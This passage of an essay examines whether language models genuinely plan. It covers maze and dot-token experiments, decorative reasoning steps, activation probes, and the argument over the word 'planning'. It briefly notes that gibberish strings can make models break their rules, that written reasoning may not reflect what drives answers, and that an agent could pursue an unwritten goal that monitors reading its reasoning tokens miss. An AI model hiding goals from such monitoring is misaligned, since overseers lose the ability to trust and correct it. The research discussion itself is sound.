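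The skeptic replies that mathematics and code are special because a computer can often check the answers. A system may check its answers as it works, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does with Lean, and then the checker deserves part of the credit. Bubeck denies that OpenAI used anything like this for the unit distance proof. Developers can also use checking during training, rewarding a model for correct results until it has learned what the steps toward them look like. According to Kambhampati, a model trained this way doesn't have to learn a general procedure.

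He is right that it doesn't have to, but how a model acquired an ability doesn't tell us what the ability is. Students also learn mathematics by having teachers mark their answers, and some learn methods that work on new problems. The reply is more useful as a prediction that models will do much worse in areas where developers couldn't check answers.

Newly invented planning domains would be a good test of whether a model depends on having seen similar examples. Researchers could write them after the model's training had ended, make them structurally unlike published ones, and use a classical planner to match their difficulty to that of familiar domains. A validator whose verdicts the model had never trained on could score the results. If the model did about as well in the new domains, even as the tasks grew, skeptics should give up the claim that it depends on similar examples. If its score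 collapsed on small tasks that classical planners solve easily, and many of its wrong moves would have been right in a familiar domain, optimists should accept that claim. The eight competition domains that Corrêa and colleagues used can't settle the question, because all existed before Gemini 3.1 Pro's training.

### Whether the written steps do the work

Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about reasoning tokens, but Kambhampati's position is easy to exaggerate. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens improve models' answers and that some passages may make sense to a reader. They claim that the tokens can help without making sense to a reader, so sensible-sounding text before an answer is not a reason to trust the answer.

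They suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some text $A$ such that

$$\Pr[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A] > \Pr[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T].$$

Training teaches the model to produce a useful $A$ for each task. $A$ doesn't have to be readable to be useful, just as strings of gibberish can sometimes get a model to break its rules.

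*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between this and Bubeck's. On this view, the tokens store the state of a computation between forward passes, so their content matters a great deal, but that content may not be what the English words mean.

#### Records of the wrong maze

In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on the same 500,000 mazes but shuffled the search records, so that each maze came with another maze's record. They trained a third model on mazes and routes alone.

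| What came before the route in training | New mazes of the same kind solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct search record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| The record for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on irrelevant records did slightly better than the one trained on correct records, and both did far better than the model trained without records. When the researchers mixed correct and irrelevant records, accuracy fell and then recovered as the irrelevant share grew, which suggests that consistency mattered more than correctness. The advantage of irrelevant records was larger when the training mazes had loops. Accuracy on new mazes with loops was then 89.1% with irrelevant records and 56.2% with correct ones.

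Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes then raised the score of the model trained on correct records of mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of its correct answers with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, so a model can evidently improve at a task while writing valid steps less often.

This shows that a small model can benefit from writing text that, read as a search record, has nothing to do with its task. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct records ignores them, because the two models may work differently. Researchers could test this by changing a record halfway through and seeing whether the route changes to match.

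The result is also hard to explain as approximate retrieval. The model solved more than 80% of mazes it had never seen while writing an irrelevant search record, so it must have worked out the routes in its activations. There were too many possible mazes for it to have stored them.

#### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a model can benefit from producing meaningless text before it answers. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both multiples of ten. When the model had to answer immediately, it failed on longer lists. When it could first produce a row of dots, it got every answer right, because the dots gave it more computation to use before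 answering.

But the model learned to use the dots only after training that included written solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time. Solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to do so. In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found that some large models also benefit from dots without special training, but process dots and written steps differently.

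The theoretical limit of dots gives optimists one of their better arguments. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let it carry the result of one step forward to the next. Computer scientists believe that a model with dots alone can't solve certain problems at every size, such as finding whether a path connects two points in a network. A model that writes out enough steps can solve them at every size. Planning tasks often involve finding such paths, so the content of the tokens should matter when the tasks are large enough. The maze results don't contradict this, because the theory is about problems that grow without limit, and the mazes were all the same size.

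#### Steps with little effect

The evidence about larger models comes mostly from mathematics. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer shifted. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average of the two shifts:

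$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

A step counted as decorative if its score was 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moved the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

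Some of these steps may be useful even though they don't change the answer, just as it is sensible to check a sum that turns out to be correct. But in one of the researchers' examples, after they altered the numbers earlier in the text, a model wrote out a correct check and then still gave a wrong answer.

Optimists can point to other findings in the same results. Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely affected accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it. So the content of some steps matters, even if a reader can't easily tell which.

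#### Activations that beat the output

Huang and colleagues found that models' activations can also contain information that their answers don't reflect. They asked Qwen3.5 models of up to 27 billion parameters whether possible answers to ACPBench Hard questions were valid. The models were right 50% of the time, while a probe that read their activations was right 66% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was largest for questions about what an action changes, where the probe reached 88%.

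This result counts against treating a model's text as a full report of what goes on inside it, and against the claim that models lack the relevant information. But the researchers trained the probe on the correct verdicts, so it may have computed some of them from other information in the activations. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had reached a verdict and failed to report it.

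#### Which result would settle it

The cleanest results on reasoning tokens come from very small models, and the results on larger models concern mathematics or judging answers. Optimists can reasonably say that none of this shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-6.2 Astra solves a planning task. They can add that Gemini wrote more reasoning tokens when the names were obfuscated, which may mean that the task required more reasoning. A skeptic could reply that unfamiliar prompts simply lead to longer text. Kambhampati and colleagues report that one of their maze models wrote extremely long search records for an empty grid, where the route was trivial.

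Outsiders can't easily investigate, because developers no longer publish the raw reasoning tokens of their best models. Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini exposes its reasoning tokens, but Kambhampati and colleagues and Quanta Magazine both report that Google withholds the raw ones. If Google does withhold them, the evidence about which domains Gemini recognized may come from summaries.

A developer could settle this disagreement by taking a planning task on which a strong model does well, interrupting the model partway through, and changing one statement in its chain of thought, such as "B is now clear" to "C is still on B". If the model then removed C from B, and made similar adjustments on many other tasks, the written statements would be guiding its choice of actions. Kambhampati should then accept that the model relies heavily on its written steps. If the edits made no difference,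 or irrelevant text of the same length worked just as well, Bubeck should stop citing the chain of thought as evidence of how the model found its answer.

### How far the success extends

The remaining factual disagreement is about which kinds of task models succeed on. Someone could be wrong about this whether or not they think models rely on retrieval. For example, Kambhampati could accept that models succeed on every kind of task and still deny that they use a general procedure.

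The two sides disagree little about current models' ability to find shortest plans. Corrêa and colleagues say they know of no method that relies only on a language model and guarantees a shortest plan. Longer tasks are less settled. Monti's group suspects a limit in the models' architecture, while Corrêa and colleagues leave open how far the upward trend will continue.

Unsolvable tasks might also help show how models work. A procedure that explores every reachable state will eventually find that the goal isn't among them. A model that recombines solutions will tend to produce something that looks like a solution, since most of its examples end with one. The impossible River Crossing puzzles could have served as a test. Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were unsolvable, but didn't report how many times this happened.

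Acting in an environment adds a further difficulty. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a model can revise a bad move in its reasoning tokens but may be unable to reverse a call to an outside tool. For example, if the model has already sent an instruction to load a package onto the wrong airplane, it may be too late to correct the mistake.

The table lists results that should change each side's mind about how far the success extends.

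| Question | Should move a skeptic | Should move an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | On tasks much longer than any in training, success falls no faster than a constant rate of slips would predict | Success still collapses at about the same length in each new generation of models |
| Shortest plans | When asked for a shortest plan, a model finds one about as often as the best classical planners do | Models' plans remain far too long on large tasks, even with many more reasoning tokens |
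| Unsolvable goals | A model identifies most unsolvable tasks, including obfuscated ones, and rarely rejects solvable ones | Models that solve most solvable tasks still give confident plans for impossible goals |
| Acting in an environment | A model completes as many tasks when acting step by step as when writing a complete plan | The strongest models still do much worse when acting, with ample time and information |

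The test of unsolvable goals would probably be the easiest to run, because anyone with access to a current model could repeat what Kambhampati's group did with o1-preview.

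## Whether the choice of word matters

Kambhampati's dispute with Corrêa and colleagues is partly about the word "plan". But even that part isn't *merely* verbal if something important depends on the word.

### Words worth arguing about

Besides "murder", Chalmers's examples of such words include "marriage", whose legal meaning can change people's lives. What a contract requires can also depend on the meaning of a word. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the man he paid may be having a verbal dispute about "argument", but they can't set it aside, because the word's meaning determines whether he got what he paid for.

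Other words express strong approval or blame. A philosopher can distinguish two senses of "torture", but people's attitudes to an act may change greatly if their community counts it as torture. The community then faces a practical question about what it *ought* to count as torture.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call arguments over such questions metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose two officials agree about exactly what an interrogator did. One says it was torture, the other says it wasn't, and each is right by their own definition. They still disagree about which definition people should use, and each promotes their own by using the word that way, without mentioning definitions. Giving each definition its own word, "torture₁" and "torture₂", wouldn't end the dispute, because they are arguing about which acts should attract the condemnation the ordinary word carries.

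"Planning" has much less force than "torture", but using it can still have consequences. A company that buys software advertised as planning its deliveries could end up in the same position as the Monty Python customer. The word can also affect whom people blame. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, saying that a system "decided" something makes responsibility seem less clear than saying that a company configured, tested and deployed the system. Saying that a system "planned" something could have the same effect.

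Researchers and companies also gain credit by claiming abilities for their models. Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine about a habit of claiming abilities early because the claims might eventually come true: "That's not science. That is investment." The title of his group's paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, is openly an instruction about how to talk. Much of the negotiation over the word "planning" is less open, so readers can easily mistake it for a disagreement about models.

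### The case for strict use

Drew McDermott's 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* describes sloppy habits in his own field. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to the habits himself. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a researcher hopes part of a program will do.

McDermott argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead himself most of all. He advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out part of understanding.

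Researchers who have to call a program "G0034" find out whether their confidence in it depended on a name. McDermott later applied the same idea to planning programs by introducing obfuscation.

McDermott did not object to such words when researchers had justified using them. He led the committee that designed PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) also quotes Phil Agre, who wrote in the 1990s that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems that people could describe in "intentional vocabulary", such as "planning". Agre thought AI researchers' vague vocabulary made methods seem more widely applicable than they were and made it harder for designers to imagine alternatives, though he didn't think the researchers were consciously deceiving anyone.

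The names of tests can mislead in the same way. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, point out that a name like "general language understanding" reveals an assumption that good scores require humanlike understanding. Skeptics gave their own benchmark a similar name, PlanBench, but when o1-preview solved 98% of the benchmark's ordinary Blocksworld tasks, they did not conclude that the model could plan.

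#### Strategic polysemy

A word is polysemous if it has two or more related meanings. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms are polysemous in a way that benefits the people who use them. The ordinary meaning impresses the public and investors, and the speaker can fall back on a narrow technical meaning if anyone objects. LaCroix et al. call this "glosslighting". Using a term this way can count as glosslighting without any intent to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the wording that causes it.

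One example from LaCroix and colleagues is the 2022 paper that popularized chain-of-thought prompting. Its text leaves open whether a neural network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the prompts elicit reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues also include "planning / deliberation" in a list of words that work similarly, and quote Google's description of AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory".

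"Planning" is a less clear case than "hallucination", another of their examples, because computer scientists have used "planning" as a technical term for decades. LaCroix and colleagues mention "planning loops" among the established methods behind AI agents. They make a similar concession about "agent", and say they are concerned with how its meaning drifts outside technical work. A planning researcher who hears that Gemini rivals the best planners will probably think of the number of tasks solved, while an investor may imagine something like a good project manager.

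LaCroix and colleagues think that researchers can't avoid this by stating which sense they mean, because nonspecialists will predictably take the ordinary meaning despite any "scare quotes, caveats, or footnotes". They are right that a caveat in the text doesn't help people who see only the title. A qualifier in the title may not help much either, since someone who doesn't know what "latent planning" means may notice only "planning". But their evidence is mostly examples of wording. It doesn't show how many readers end up with false beliefs, or how many would be misled if the qualifier were clearer.

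#### From "it plans" to "it doesn't need a checker"

The most practical reason to use "plan" strictly is that someone who hears that a model can plan may use its plans without checking them. This is fairly safe with a classical planner, which normally fails by running out of time or memory and returning nothing, so any plan it does return should work. A language model can fail by returning a plan that doesn't work. Someone without a validator could therefore use Scorpion Maidu's 234 plans fairly safely, but wouldn't know which of Gemini's plans were the 245 that worked.

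But reserving "planning" for systems that compare courses of action wouldn't solve this problem. People sometimes fail small Blocksworld tasks, and nobody concludes that they can't plan. A company would still need to check the plans of a system that met the strict standard.

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things". She has a point, because a model that follows a general procedure is more likely to keep working when the tasks change. That is a good reason to investigate how models find their plans, but researchers can report what they learn without deciding whether to call what the models do "planning".

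Stating what "can plan" means works well here. The company has what it needs if the person who decides whether to keep the checker is told, "It returns a valid plan about two-thirds of the time on tasks like these, and you can't tell which plans are valid without a checker."

### The case for liberal use

Strict use also has dangers, because people can withhold a word for bad reasons. One is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, concluding that models lack sophisticated abilities because they were trained to predict tokens. Even if a model only predicted tokens, it might do so *by* planning.

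*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) comes close to this fallacy. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function $\kappa$ that takes a text $x$ and gives each possible next token $y$ a probability $\kappa(y \mid x)$. It argues that outputs that look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities in this function, not explicit logical mechanisms.

The description is accurate, but it also fits systems that plainly plan. Suppose a program reads a planning task and whatever part of a plan is already on the page, runs a classical planner, and prints the next token of the planner's solution. If $f(x)$ is that token, the program is the Markov kernel

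$$\kappa(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

So the fact that something is a Markov kernel doesn't show that it can't plan. Højer's better argument is that training on text doesn't guarantee logical consistency. That is true, but only experiments can show how consistent a trained model is.

Saying which sense of "plan" is meant makes the redescription fallacy easier to refute, though it doesn't prevent it. Someone could still say that models can't plan *in the outcome sense* because they only predict tokens, but we could then use a validator to prove that person wrong. Using the word more generously wouldn't prevent the fallacy either.

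#### Moving the standard

Optimists also suspect that skeptics will raise the standard whenever a model meets it. There is a simple limit on how far a skeptic can reasonably do this. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model plans in some fixed sense, and suppose the model might either pass or fail a test. Then

$$P(H) = P(\text{pass})\,P(H \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(H \mid \text{fail}).$$

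The probability of $H$ before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a pass and after a fail, so if failing would make $H$ less likely, passing must make it more likely. Skeptics who treated GPT-4's collapse on obfuscated tasks as evidence against planning should therefore treat Gemini's small drop as some evidence for it. That evidence may be weak if a model could also pass without planning.

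It can be fair to introduce a harder test after a success, though. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how a language model called BERT did almost as well as people on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" often gave away the answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. The revised test kept the same standard for understanding an argument but removed a way to pass without meeting it.

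Skeptics can point out a flaw in a test without moving the standard, as long as they don't change what they mean by "planning". Kambhampati already asked in a 2024 essay whether models were searching for plans or retrieving them, so he isn't adding a requirement when he asks the same about Gemini. Most complaints about moving standards would be easy to settle if each side stated what it means by "planning" and what score would count as passing before each test.

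#### Planning that nobody writes down

People who hear that models can't plan may not look for preparation that never appears in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's early choice of rhymes, for example, showed up only in its activations. A company that monitors an agent only by reading its reasoning tokens could likewise miss a goal that the agent is pursuing but hasn't written down.

But researchers can decline to say that a model "plans" without overlooking what it does. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed its representation of a square, its next move fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner count this as a world model in a minimal sense, but see no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out several possible sequences of moves to find the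 best one. They can doubt this specific ability and still recognize what the model does, whereas the broader claim "Othello-GPT can't plan" might have discouraged someone from looking at its activations at all.

A bolder proposal is to widen the meaning of "planning". Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, which belong in "a larger zoo of related concepts". One could likewise count Gemini's way of finding plans as a nonhuman form of planning. Whether this is a good idea depends largely on whether people would then stop assuming that a system that plans has a human planner's other abilities.

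### Three ways to avoid the confusion

Researchers could keep the word "plan" and add a qualifier or a subscript, as in "plans in the outcome sense". This takes little effort and keeps the connection with earlier research. It would also make surveys more informative. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Two people with identical beliefs about models could have given opposite answers if they disagreed about what was trivial. But people drop qualifiers when they repeat a claim.

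A second option is to report properties that someone has checked. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this in October 2026 by giving separate figures for solving tasks and for recognizing unsolvable ones. A statement that a model "returned valid plans for 245 of 360 new tasks" is harder to turn into a claim about humanlike foresight.

Højer suggests a more general property to measure, which is how much a model's output probabilities change when someone alters the prompt without altering its logic. If $t(x)$ is the altered prompt and $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, the model is stable to within $\epsilon$ if

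$$d\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon .$$

Obfuscation is an alteration of this kind, although researchers would have to translate the random strings back before comparing the outputs. They would also have to report the number of valid plans alongside stability, since a model that always gave the same useless plan would be perfectly stable.

The third option is to stop using the word. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* recommends more accurate language for AI systems, while admitting that it may feel awkward at first. A bigger problem is finding a neutral replacement. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", which he says lacks the psychological connotations, but LaCroix and colleagues include "inference" in their table of "hype-laden" terms.

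Their table translates "reasoning" partly as "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations". Kambhampati might accept that description, but Bubeck could reasonably object that it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. McDermott's "G0034" is neutral, but nobody who saw it in a title would know what the paper was about. It works better as an exercise for researchers deciding what their evidence shows.

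The Quanta Magazine essay defends the continued use of "reasoning" by comparing it to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that a car contains horses. But one mechanical horsepower is about 746 watts, so a buyer who sees the figure knows how much power the engine can deliver. "Planning" has no agreed unit, and people infer from the word what a model can be trusted to do.

The best compromise for research papers is probably to use a qualified term and state which properties the researchers checked. A company choosing delivery software needs to know the properties more than the term. Tal Linzen remarked that reliability matters whatever people call the process, which is good advice for such a company. It should find out how often the software's plans work on deliveries like its own, and keep checking the plans.
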